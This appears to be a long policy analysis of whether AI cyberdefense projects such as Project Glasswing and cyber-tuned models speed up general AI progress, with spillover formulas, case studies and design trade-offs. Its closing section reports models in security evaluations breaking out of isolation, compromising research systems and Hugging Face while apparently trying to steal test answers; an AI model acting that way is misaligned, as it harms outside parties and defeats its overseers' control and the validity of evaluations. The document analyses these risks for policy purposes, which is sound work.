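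Defensive tools do jobs similar to those in AI research. A scaffold that divides a codebase among hundreds of agents and sorts their reports could also divide up a list of experiments and sort the results. Isolated computers that let agents test exploits safely can also run experimental code that might crash. If a checker can run hidden tests on a security patch, it can grade other code that an agent writes, including code for training models.

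Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which had nothing to do with defense, shows that a system of this kind may depend little on its subject. In September 2026 the company published a computer-checked proof of the theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days under a researcher's direction. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform for formal mathematics that tracks which statements still need proof.

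*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt without Prove2Me or a researcher in charge. One agent led and 999 others helped, using ordinary programming tools, a shared code repository, an automatic grader, and a database in which they claimed tasks and left notes. They finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first attempt. However, Anthropic gave them a head start with a list of intermediate steps and 47 smaller results from the first project.

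Nearly everything in this setup except the proof checker and the mathematical library would suit other work. The agents could repair software if their work were graded with security tests, or look for faster ways to train a model if it were graded on training speed.

Anthropic's safety precautions also let it run more agents. When the agents shared one machine, it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power at about 100 agents, and Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the runs of that size. Giving each agent its own isolated virtual machine removed this limit and kept the agents off the internet. A developer that pays for better isolation to prevent accidents may therefore be able to run many more agents on its own research.

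The benefit to AI research may not last long, though. Prove2Me rescued the first project, but two months later agents running a newer model did without it. Forethought warns that fast-changing AI systems can make work on an application obsolete, and considers good datasets a safer investment than scaffolds designed for one model. By that reasoning, a scaffold for scanning code might help AI researchers for a few months, while a large collection of real flaws with automatic tests could help train several generations of models.

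AI companies would build many of these tools anyway. Chan and colleagues note that recent products such as Codex and Claude Code focus on automating software engineering, a large part of AI research. Defensive work causes spillover only if it gives AI companies tools they would otherwise have lacked or received later.

### Why tools may matter more than revenue

Revenue speeds up AI mainly by buying computing power, so the effect of revenue depends on how much progress comes from computing power. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent gains have come mostly from better algorithms. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). An outside estimate in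 Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* also supports Kaplan's view. It found that developers need about one-sixth as much training computation each year as the year before to reach the same capability.

Kaplan's data also show how much a model can gain after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after this stage, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 outscored GPT-4.5 by 149 to 137 despite a worse pretraining result. Kaplan uses these examples to illustrate the effect of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a developer would train on patching tasks. The comparisons are imperfect because the companies measured pretraining on different data and tested the models under different settings. A developer can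 also improve reinforcement learning by adding tasks or computing power, not only by finding a better algorithm.

Better data may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined published methods for building models with public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest scale tested, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while the newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments covered only pretraining and used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so they are weak evidence about patching tasks. But they suggest that a defensive project's data could be worth more to AI developers than its software.

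If progress depends heavily on finding better methods and data, a tool that speeds up that search could matter more than extra revenue. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects AI to take over more research on algorithms and thinks progress could accelerate even without much larger training runs (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He still considers computing power an important foundation for AI research.

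AI may already be speeding up its own development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. None of this evidence shows how much defensive tools contributed.

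Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives computing power a larger role. The training run that produces a model is only part of what a developer spends on computing, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

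Labor here includes both human and AI work. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. Allowing for that increase cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to under 50%.

The formula makes it possible to compare the two routes. In the earlier example, $1 billion in defensive sales increased Anthropic's computing budget by 0.5%. If its research computing grew by the same percentage, software progress would speed up by about 0.2%. A tool that made research labor 0.4% more productive would have the same effect, and one that made it 10% more productive would speed up progress by about 5%. So even if computing power gets nearly half the weight, a modest improvement in research tools can speed up progress more than a large amount of defensive revenue.

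The two routes also reinforce each other, because researchers who can test more ideas need more chips. But it is unclear whether any defensive tool makes AI researchers even 0.4% more productive than the tools they would otherwise have used. A controlled trial inside an AI company could test this.

### What defense takes away from other work

Defensive work can slow general AI by drawing away talent, but how much depends on who does it. A frontier laboratory loses someone who could have improved its next model when an expert in reinforcement learning leaves to design vaccines, but it loses no one when a security analyst starts using AI to review code.

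Serving defenders also takes chips, and a developer that is short of them must divert some from other customers or from its own experiments. Diverting chips from experiments slows research immediately, while revenue from defenders may take months or years to turn into new data centers. A defensive program can therefore delay general progress at first and speed it up later. Glasswing's credits were too small relative to Anthropic's total spending to have much effect either way.

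Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how a developer allocates its computing power, and Chan and colleagues recommend tracking that allocation along with the number of researchers. If companies listed defensive work separately in these figures, outsiders could see whether it grew at the expense of general research.

Forethought judges the net effect to be very small, which is plausible for screening DNA orders and looking for viruses in wastewater, since both are far from AI research. But Forethought makes an exception for applications that automate research, because success in one field may help automate another. Large teams of agents that write, test and repair software are much closer to that exception. Forethought also points out that the market might have paid for the same work anyway. In that case, a donor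 who funds it adds less protection than expected, but also less spillover.

The balance would change if governments or companies limited the computing power that developers use to improve general capabilities. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for such a limit. The definition would exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development but count doubtful cases as capabilities work, so that companies couldn't escape the limit by relabeling their research. If the limit were binding, defensive revenue could no longer buy more computing power for general research. But researchers could still reuse a defender's scaffold or dataset to get more out of the computing power they were allowed.

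## Weighing a project and choosing a design that adds less to general progress

A defensive project can cause spillover and still be worth doing. For applications that might noticeably speed up AI, Forethought proposes comparing the expected benefit of having the application earlier with how much better prepared the world would have been if nobody had pursued it and AI had advanced more slowly.

### Earlier protection against lost preparation

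Suppose a project secures hospital software three months sooner, but also brings the next generation of frontier models forward by a week. Hospitals are safer for those three months, but people lose a week they could have used to do things like finish a safety test or replace old equipment. Someone who thinks a week would change nothing should count that loss as close to zero. Someone who shares Bostrom's view that early superintelligence would help against other dangers might even count the models' earlier arrival as a benefit.

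Forethought argues that some projects will pass this comparison whatever one's view of faster AI. It also expects the balance to shift, because forgoing AI applications does more harm as they come to drive more of what matters. But speeding up AI may also become more harmful. Losing a week probably matters more when AI is close to doing most of its own research than it did in 2022, so earlier judgments about a type of project need rechecking.

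Protection counts as a benefit only if it would otherwise have come later. Forethought describes several ways a head start can disappear, including companies filling the gap once customers will pay and automation making the same work easy to repeat. A short-lived gain can still be valuable if it comes at a crucial time. Glasswing, for example, was meant to give defenders a few months to search for flaws before attackers had similar models. Forethought suggests avoiding work that others will do anyway by choosing applications that the market funds poorly, or work that AI will be slow to automate, such as biological experiments. In software, this advice favors protecting a library run by volunteers over protecting a bank's payment system.

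A neglected field can become crowded quickly. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika gave machine learning for cyberdefense their highest ratings for neglectedness and tractability. Anthropic and OpenAI have since built large programs for finding flaws, so a new team that builds a tool for the same purpose is now much more likely to duplicate existing work.

### A checklist and its weakness

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a 15-question sheet for researchers to fill in about their own work. Six of the questions concern the balance between safety and general capability:

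- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capability?
- How might it speed up general capability or bring forward extreme risks from AI?
- Does it advance tasks that ordinary AI research already pursues?
- Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or following clear instructions?
- In people, does the skill go along with general intelligence or education?
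- Does the safety gain come from making AI more capable?

Training a frontier model on long patching jobs would get a yes on most of the yes-or-no questions, because software engineering is a common subject of AI research and long jobs require planning. Updating the database behind a DNA screening tool would get a no on nearly all of them. Many projects fall in between. The list of general goals is so broad, including prediction and classification, that a strict reader could answer yes to that question for METAGENE-1, which classifies fragments of genetic material but brings general AI hardly any closer. The sheet has no scoring rule, and Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive.

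The sheet's main weakness is that researchers assess their own work. One completed example covers a paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues that used text adventure games to test whether AI agents behave morally. To run their experiments faster, the researchers modified a popular software library to generate text from a language model more efficiently. Under the question about speeding up AI, they conceded that this "contributes to general capabilities research". But they left the box for general goals unticked, although efficiency is one of the goals listed. They explained that the change was a minor part of the work and that other tools already gave similar speedups.

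That explanation may well be right, but it came from people with a stake in the answer. A company selling a security model would have a much larger one. An outsider with access to the project could fill in the sheet instead, and the developer could publish a reply to any answer it disputes.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend measurement, which is better still. For a model adapted to patching, this means running the original and adapted versions on security tests and general benchmarks, with the same scaffold and budget.

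The choice of security benchmark also affects whether a team can measure defensive progress. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares dozens of chat models and reports that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. If a security benchmark shows the same correlation, a team can raise its score just by switching to a stronger general model, so a higher score isn't evidence of progress specific to defense. The correlation can't show whether training for the benchmark would raise general ability, so researchers need to compare general ability before and after that training.

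### A rough estimate of spillover

A simple calculation can show which projects deserve a closer look:

frontier advance in years = share of a lab's research effort × share that transfers × share that would not have happened anyway

The formula assumes that the project lasts a year and that a leading lab's entire research effort would advance the frontier by one year in that time. All the figures in the two cases below are illustrative guesses.

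In case A, a small team adapts an existing model to check patches, using 0.5% of the lab's research effort. A fifth of the team's results help with general AI, and half of that help would have come anyway. In case B, the lab devotes 10% of its research effort to training a general model on long patching jobs. Most of the gains carry over to general work, and the lab would have made few of them otherwise.

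| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research effort | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Share that transfers | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Frontier advance | 0.0005 years (about 4 hours) | 0.064 years (about 23 days) |
| Break-even ratio if protection comes 60 days earlier | about 0.003 | about 0.39 |

The break-even ratio is the number of days of frontier advance divided by the number of days of earlier protection. Case B is worthwhile only if the benefit of getting protection a day earlier is more than 0.39 times the harm of the frontier arriving a day earlier. In case A, the benefit needs to be only about 0.003 times that harm, so someone who considered a day of faster AI a hundred times as harmful as a day's delay in protection could still approve case A.

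The result for case B depends heavily on the guesses about both the advance and the benefit. If only 30% of the gains transferred and the lab would have made 70% of those anyway, the advance would shrink to about three days and the ratio to about 0.055. If other companies would have offered the same protection 15 days later, the benefit would be only 15 days and the ratio would rise to about 1.6.

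When the frontier advances sooner, defenders bear some of the harm. If attackers always get comparable models a fixed time after the leading lab, Case B gives attackers their tools 23 days earlier, so defenders gain 37 days on them rather than 60.

The formula can't represent a project that slows general progress. Suppose the 10% of effort in case B came from general research, where it would have advanced the frontier by about 37 days. Patching work with 80% transfer advances it by only 29 days, so the project delays the frontier by about a week. Estimating the last factor requires knowing what the lab's researchers would have done instead.

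The effort share also depends on which total it is measured against. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. With these assumed shares, a defensive project that used 5% of the developer's total computing power would use a tenth as much as capability research does, so confusing the two totals could put an estimate off by a factor of two.

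Equal amounts of effort may not produce equal progress either. Greenblatt's formula implies that extra researchers achieve less without extra chips. In the model of computing power, research gets faster as the AI doing it improves, so the same project could have a larger effect late in AI's development than early on. There may also be thresholds. If a patching project supplied the last thing agents needed to run long experiments unaided, it could speed up progress far more than its share of the effort suggests.

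The formula also omits investment and rivals' reactions, which matter most for small projects. If a widely admired demonstration from case A led a rival to start a training run a week early, the effect would be much larger than the four hours of direct spillover.

### What Glasswing's members gained

The benefit is also hard to measure, but Glasswing provides some evidence. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the project's twelve launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could join the project later. Mosk counted the publicly disclosed flaws in each firm's products each month, from six months before the launch to six months after, and compared the proportional changes in the two groups. This method removes fixed differences between the groups,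 such as size, but it assumes that their disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing.

The Glasswing members' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per member each month on top of an earlier average of 29. High-impact flaws increased the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as those that one can. The average member had published about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff, and that number rose to 32.

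Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%. Mosk had to end that comparison in May because some of these firms may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the project in June. The smaller figure therefore covers only the first two months, when the increase relative to the Chinese firms was also smaller than it later became. But the Chinese firms are a less natural comparison, since they are smaller and disclose flaws under different rules.

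Mosk also found that, before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the members' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, this share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large firms outside China. The share can fall without any attacks being prevented if more flaws are disclosed. For example, if attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 flaws one year and 14 of 2,200 the next, the share drops from 1.4% to 0.6%.

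Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". In the main window, attackers exploited eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months, compared with 59 of the Glasswing members'. These counts are too small to detect a moderate change in attacks, though they rule out a doubling. Any prevention may also take time to appear, because attackers had developed many of the April-to-September attacks before the launch. The study provides good evidence that members found more hidden flaws, but no evidence yet that they suffered fewer attacks.

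Fixes kept up with discoveries for flaws that became public. Vendors took no longer than before to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on reports from outside researchers, and the main Linux distributors still typically shipped fixes within a day. But these figures leave out flaws that haven't been fixed yet. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month. Mosk also couldn't observe whether users installed the patches.

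Some of the benefit reached companies without the model. After the launch, outside researchers who had specialized in the members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Part of this shift may have begun before Glasswing, but whatever protection the shift added came from people searching in different places, which did not speed up general AI progress.

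These results can't be used directly in the break-even ratio. They measure the effect of Mythos Preview together with the free credits and staff time that came with it. They don't show how many days earlier each flaw was found, or what the members could have found by spending the same amount on an older model. Mosk adjusted for the fact that Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's public models, such as Opus 4.6, and still found an effect of access to Mythos Preview. That suggests the newer model mattered, but the adjustment doesn't account for differences in spending.

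### Choosing between designs

Comparing a project only with doing nothing can be misleading, because there is usually another way to build it. Suppose the lab in case B could keep its patching data out of its general models, cutting the share that transfers from 0.8 to 0.1. The frontier would then advance by about three days instead of 23. Suppose also that this separation delays the tool, so protection comes 50 days earlier instead of 60.

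Choosing the original design now means about 20 more days of frontier advance and ten more days of protection. That is a good trade only if the benefit of a day of protection is more than twice the harm of reaching the frontier a day earlier. So case B could pass the test against doing nothing, at 0.39, and still be the wrong choice.

The table compares six designs. A project can combine several of them.

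| Design | Cost to defenders | How it can still speed up general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Older model with a better scaffold | More engineering and computing time; may miss subtle flaws | Other teams can reuse the scaffold |
| Narrow model | Needs good data for each task and helps little outside it | Very little, unless its data suits general training |
| Variant that refuses less | Vetting and monitoring; more harm if attackers get access | Mainly through revenue |
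| Restricted access | People left out lose protection | Does not undo spillover from training; may provoke rivals |
| Defensive data kept out of general models | Extra training for each new model; general models stay weaker at security | Others can copy the training method |
| Money for maintainers and patch rollout | Slow, and skilled people are scarce | Almost none |

An older model is the natural starting point for finding flaws. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reports that sophisticated scaffolds get steadily stronger security skills out of existing models by giving them more computing time. The extra time is often affordable. Fort's scan of FreeBSD's kernel cost less than $100, so a search ten times as thorough would still fit most companies' budgets.

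The remaining concern is that AI researchers could reuse the scaffold. This is more likely for software that coordinates hundreds of agents, which has many uses outside security, than for the parts that hold security knowledge. OpenAI's scanning product, Codex Security, builds a model of the threats to a particular codebase and explores how an attacker might get in, and this knowledge has few other uses. A defensive team can limit spillover by using existing coordination software and focusing its own work on the parts specific to security.

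Narrow models add less to general AI than any other design that involves training. They suit jobs with plenty of data and a fixed question, such as recognizing viral sequences, but are a poor choice when the job keeps changing. For example, a team that has to retrain its detector for every new programming language may find that an older general model costs less and protects more.

### Variants that refuse less

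General models often refuse legitimate security work because a request to test a flaw looks much like a request to exploit it. A developer can give vetted defenders a version that allows this work but is no more capable. This version improves protection and adds little to general AI progress, apart from what its revenue funds.

GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI announced a week after Glasswing, only partly fits this description. OpenAI trained it to refuse less, but also describes it as "purposely fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities". One of these is analyzing compiled programs without their source code, which helps defenders study malware. OpenAI gave the model to government testing institutes in the United States and Britain to evaluate its security skills and safeguards. Comparing GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Cyber on the same general benchmarks would show whether the extra training also made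 the model better at other work.

GPT-5.5-Cyber is a clearer example. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained the first version mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI advised most security teams to use ordinary GPT-5.5 with looser filters, which requires no new training.

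OpenAI demonstrated the difference with a publicly known flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploits it. With looser filters for vetted users, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. A defender needs both to check that a patch works. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber would build a tool for attacking a live target, which a company might want for testing its own defenses.

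A model that will attack a live target is more dangerous in the wrong hands, so this design reduces spillover but worsens the dual-use problem. OpenAI responds by checking customers' identities and monitoring what they do. It also warns that customers who want it to retain none of their data may get only limited access to its most permissive models. Organizations with very sensitive code may be unwilling to accept this trade-off.

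OpenAI's later security models put more weight on capability. In August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had "trained to improve capabilities". In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* described the model as "a major leap in security research". Models that share the "Cyber" label have quite different designs, so a buyer or funder who cares about spillover should ask what the extra training changed.

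### Restricting access and separating data

Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers. Restrictions like this address dual use, but they reduce spillover only slightly, by limiting sales.

Restricting access also reduces protection. Mosk estimates that access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws that members disclosed, relative to the trend at the excluded Chinese firms. Those firms and the people who rely on their products missed out on any such gain. Mosk does not settle whether excluded countries will respond by building their own defensive models, which would add to spillover if they trained stronger general models to do it.

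Separating the data addresses spillover more directly. A developer first trains its general model as usual, then makes a copy and trains only the copy on security tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber has roughly this structure, since OpenAI built it on the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. The security training can't improve the general model as long as nothing the copy learns is passed back to it. The separation fails if the developer trains its next general model on the same tasks.

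This design has drawbacks. The developer has to repeat the security training for every new model. Programmers who use the general model will also get weaker review as they write code, which matters because preventing a flaw is better than finding it later. And if the developer replaces the security training in the general model with ordinary coding tasks, that model may end up just as strong.

Outsiders currently have few ways to check how training data is used. A funder who pays for a collection of flaws and tests could license it for security models only and require the developer to state each year which models it has trained on the collection. Publishing the collection would help more defenders, but it would also let every AI developer train on it. To reduce this problem, a team could publish the flaws and fixes, which are mostly public already, but share the automatic graders needed for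 reinforcement learning only with defenders.

### Paying for fixes

Mosk expects fixing flaws to become the main constraint, and a patch protects only the users who install it. Money for maintainers, testing and installation can therefore add protection without a stronger model. Suppose a company's tools find 1,000 serious flaws a year, its staff can fix 300, and customers install 60% of the fixes promptly. A better model that finds 2,000 flaws would help only by letting staff choose more urgent ones to fix. Hiring enough people to fix 400 would protect customers against 60 more flaws, and then raising prompt installation from 60% to 80% would protect them against another 80.

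Existing models can help with this work without a new training run. OpenAI offers selected maintainers of important open-source projects free credits and conditional access to Codex Security, partly to reduce the burden of reviewing code. It also describes how network companies can block likely attacks on a flaw while customers wait for the patch.

Money can't remove every obstacle. Training a maintainer takes years, some volunteers don't want a paid job, and a hospital may be unable to shut down a machine to update it. Patches also don't help with flaws nobody has found. A sensible budget would therefore depend on the backlog, with money going to better search when maintainers have time to spare and to more maintainers when reports pile up.

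### Signs that a project has drifted

A project that at first adds little to general AI progress can turn into general AI development without anyone deciding that it should. A change in how the team measures success is often an early sign. If the team starts to emphasize general coding scores in its reports, or cites them when asking for money, general capability has become one of its goals. Answering Hendrycks and Mazeika's questions at the start of the project and again a year later, then comparing the answers, would help reveal such a change, particularly if an outsider answers them both times.

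The training tasks may also broaden. A team that runs out of security flaws to train on might add ordinary bugs, then new features, then office work, because variety makes the model more reliable. The evidence on transfer suggests that variety also makes training carry over to other tasks. Funders can ask what share of the tasks concerns security, and what the model would lose if the team removed the rest.

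The original estimate of spillover is also too low if a lab's AI researchers adopt the scaffold for their own experiments, or if the security data is used to train the next general model, because more of the work then transfers to general AI. A team that switches to each new frontier model on the day of its release, without testing whether the old one still suffices, adds to demand for stronger models that it may not need.

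Some improvements are hard to classify. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, so that an agent testing one company's systems doesn't enter another's. This makes the agent safer, but an agent that follows its instructions is also more useful for almost any job, and following clear instructions is on Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of general goals. Few people would want a developer to leave this training out, but it should still count as spillover if the method goes into general models, because the estimate concerns the pace of AI.

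The clearest warning sign is a growing backlog of unfixed flaws at a project that keeps spending on better ways to find them. Each improvement to the model then speeds up general AI progress but makes hardly anyone safer. An outside funder can check for this without seeing the lab's secrets by asking every quarter how many confirmed flaws are waiting for a patch and how long the oldest has waited.

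## Does defense justify training stronger models?

Weighing a single project takes for granted that developers will go on training frontier models. Some people see defense as a reason to train them in the first place. Supporters seldom spell out the whole argument, but it needs four premises:

1. Attackers will soon have strong models.
2. Defenders need even stronger models first.
3. Careful developers should build those models, because otherwise less careful ones will.
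4. Building them will help more than it harms by bringing the dangers of AI forward.

Much of the evidence that supporters offer shows only that defenders should use the models they already have.

### Attackers are a few months behind

The first premise is well supported. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) points out that malicious actors already use AI to scale up their attacks and that AI lowers the skill they need. In his August 2026 essay *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman puts the security skills of recent open-weight models "only a few months behind the frontier". Joshua Saxe gives the same lag in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He adds that attackers can make an open-weight model more useful to them than a closed one by removing its safety training and then training it further for attacks. They also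 have good reason to avoid closed models, whose developers watch for abuse and block it.

Attackers can have a strong model without doing great damage with it. Saxe notes that AI has been good at social engineering, or tricking people into giving up access, for a few years without transforming how attackers work. Threat reports from the large AI companies mostly describe AI improving familiar tactics. But Saxe was writing at the start of July 2026, so this evidence mainly concerns older models.

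Developers of open-weight models can also copy leading laboratories' published methods and train on frontier models' outputs, so a stronger frontier model may hasten the threat it is supposed to counter. CPO Magazine's *OpenAI* article on the industry's call for collective defense makes a related complaint that OpenAI is perhaps the company most directly responsible for the new danger.

The usual reply is that somebody else would have produced these skills anyway. The prominent security writer Bruce Schneier gives this some support in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. He dismissed Glasswing as "very much a PR play", but he also thought the change was coming whatever Anthropic did, and that it might have come six months earlier or six months later. That uncertainty is as long as the head start defenders hope for, so the reply doesn't settle whether a particular company's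 work made things worse.

### How long the head start lasts

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint from October 2026, calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favor defenders. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes this window as the head start that defenders with frontier models have over attackers with open-weight ones. Defenders can also give AI agents direct access to their own code.

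Saxe lists further advantages. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check software before releasing it. They may also gain more from AI, because a skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organization without it. These are good points about defenders as a group, but they are less reassuring for a hospital with no security staff, which can't use a bank's chips or engineers.

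Schneier sees another advantage for defenders, which he expects to shrink: an AI can find and fix a flaw more easily than it can find one and turn it into an attack. Results from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real flaws, suggest that new models can quickly reduce this advantage. Mythos Preview turned 157 of the flaws into working exploits, GPT-5.5 turned 120, and the slightly older GPT-5.4 only 54. Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes these figures from the benchmark's developers, who report that every other pairing of a model with an agent system solved fewer than 15. If this pattern continues, later models will improve most at turning flaws into attacks, a step that attackers need and defenders can often skip.

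Training a stronger model sooner lengthens the window between defenders' and attackers' access only if attackers don't get a comparable model sooner by the same amount. Suppose attackers get a comparable open-weight model six months after defenders get a frontier one, and defenders need four months to find vulnerabilities, fix them and install the patches. Defenders then finish two months before attackers get their model. Training the frontier model a month earlier wouldn't change that lead if the open-weight model also came a month earlier. If the open-weight model came only 24 days earlier, defenders would gain six days. Halving the four months of repair work would gain them two months in either case.

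So the second premise depends on how much progress at the frontier speeds up attackers' models. If those models would improve just as fast whatever the leading laboratories did, defenders who stopped at today's models would eventually face attackers with better ones, and training a frontier model sooner would extend the defenders' lead by all the time gained. Defenders would gain little from training it sooner if attackers' models improve mainly because the frontier does. Both effects probably occur, and nobody seems to have measured their relative size.

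The chart of the window in OpenAI's *Defense Factory* can't show whether defense justifies training stronger models, because it doesn't include a case in which the frontier rises more slowly. In the chart, the frontier rises throughout, while defenders' ability stays flat until they adopt continuous defense, then climbs to the frontier and rises with it. According to the caption, the curves are illustrative, not measurements or forecasts.

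### From using a model to training the next one

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, it promised to scale defense "in lockstep with increasing model capabilities". That is sensible if capabilities will increase anyway, but readers can easily mistake it for a reason to increase them, which it is not.

Brockman's essay gives a good example of what existing models can do. He asked the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website, which is simple and has little to attack. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes, then spent an hour fixing them, though many probably weren't exploitable on their own. Brockman tells other organizations that which tool they choose matters less than getting capable AI to their defenders now.

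OpenAI's account of securing its own systems supports the same conclusion. The company assigned more than 250 people to an emergency effort covering over 100 service areas, and they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. They used OpenAI's latest security models, so we can't tell from this effort how an older model would have done. But the obstacles OpenAI describes were mostly practical. Staff had to work out which team owned each system, build isolated copies in which agents could test flaws, and remove duplicates, which made up 37% of the findings. They also found that some fixes engineers had approved weren't actually running. A smarter model might have helped with some of this, but much of it depended on records and organization.

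Saxe wants wider access to models, which also differs from training stronger ones. He favors making closed models with frontier security skills widely available, with monitoring and quick responses to abuse. He also wants American laboratories to release stronger open-weight models, because he fears Chinese models running commands on most democracies' servers. He accepts that this would help some attackers. It would also narrow the window OpenAI describes, which depends on attackers having weaker models than defenders. Willison similarly complains that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Developers could use existing models to do much of what Saxe and Willison ask.

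Developers sometimes explicitly cite defense as a reason for training. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says the company is investing in strengthening its models as their security skills grow. Scores on capture-the-flag challenges had just risen in three months from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Brockman writes that OpenAI is starting to train models specifically to write "superhumanly secure code", which could prevent flaws rather than fix them afterward. He also hopes to use models' mathematical ability to prove software secure.

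Writing secure new code is the most promising defensive reason for further training, because that code stays useful after attackers catch up. But the 2026 models have already written proofs for 123 libraries, and nobody has shown how far existing models could go with more money, better specifications and more experts. A developer who says defense needs the next model should name a job that the current model fails at after a serious attempt, and explain why a copy of the current model trained only for that job wouldn't be enough.

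### Racing toward a useful stopping point

In *AI for AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, gives a more general reason to want capable models. He describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the development of still more capable AI. In the other, people use AI they can safely control to make later AI safer, judge risks better and restrain development when necessary. He wants the second loop to outpace the first or hold it back.

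Defensive applications belong in the second loop. Secure software would make it harder for an AI system to escape its developer's control or take over other computers, and cheap diagnostics and better vaccines would limit the damage it could do with a pathogen. Carlsmith argues that disaster is likely if AI speeds up capability research while people do the safety work without AI's help, at least if making AI safe is fairly hard and nobody slows development much.

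This doesn't justify racing without limit. Carlsmith's plan relies on a "sweet spot" at which models can greatly improve safety but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. If people can slow AI development for only a limited time, he thinks the sweet spot is the best time to do it, because AI can do a lot of safety work during the delay. He also says different uses may have different sweet spots. Frontier models may already be in the sweet spot for finding and fixing software flaws, since they find flaws faster than people can repair them. Research on controlling AI may need more capable models, but then the case for training them depends on that research, not on patching.

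Carlsmith doubts plans to race ahead and stop just before AI becomes too dangerous, partly because racing creates momentum. He also worries that AI for safety could provide "cover" for dangerous development or accidentally speed up general AI. He quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues (2024), who object that such plans have their steps in the wrong order, because people must work out how to control AI before they can safely rely on its help.

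That objection is weaker for defensive tasks where people can use proof checkers and hidden tests to check finished work from a model they don't trust. But these checks don't make the model safe while it is working, as OpenAI learned in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

During internal security evaluations, OpenAI's models broke through controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research systems. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. According to Willison, the models were trying to steal the answers to the test.

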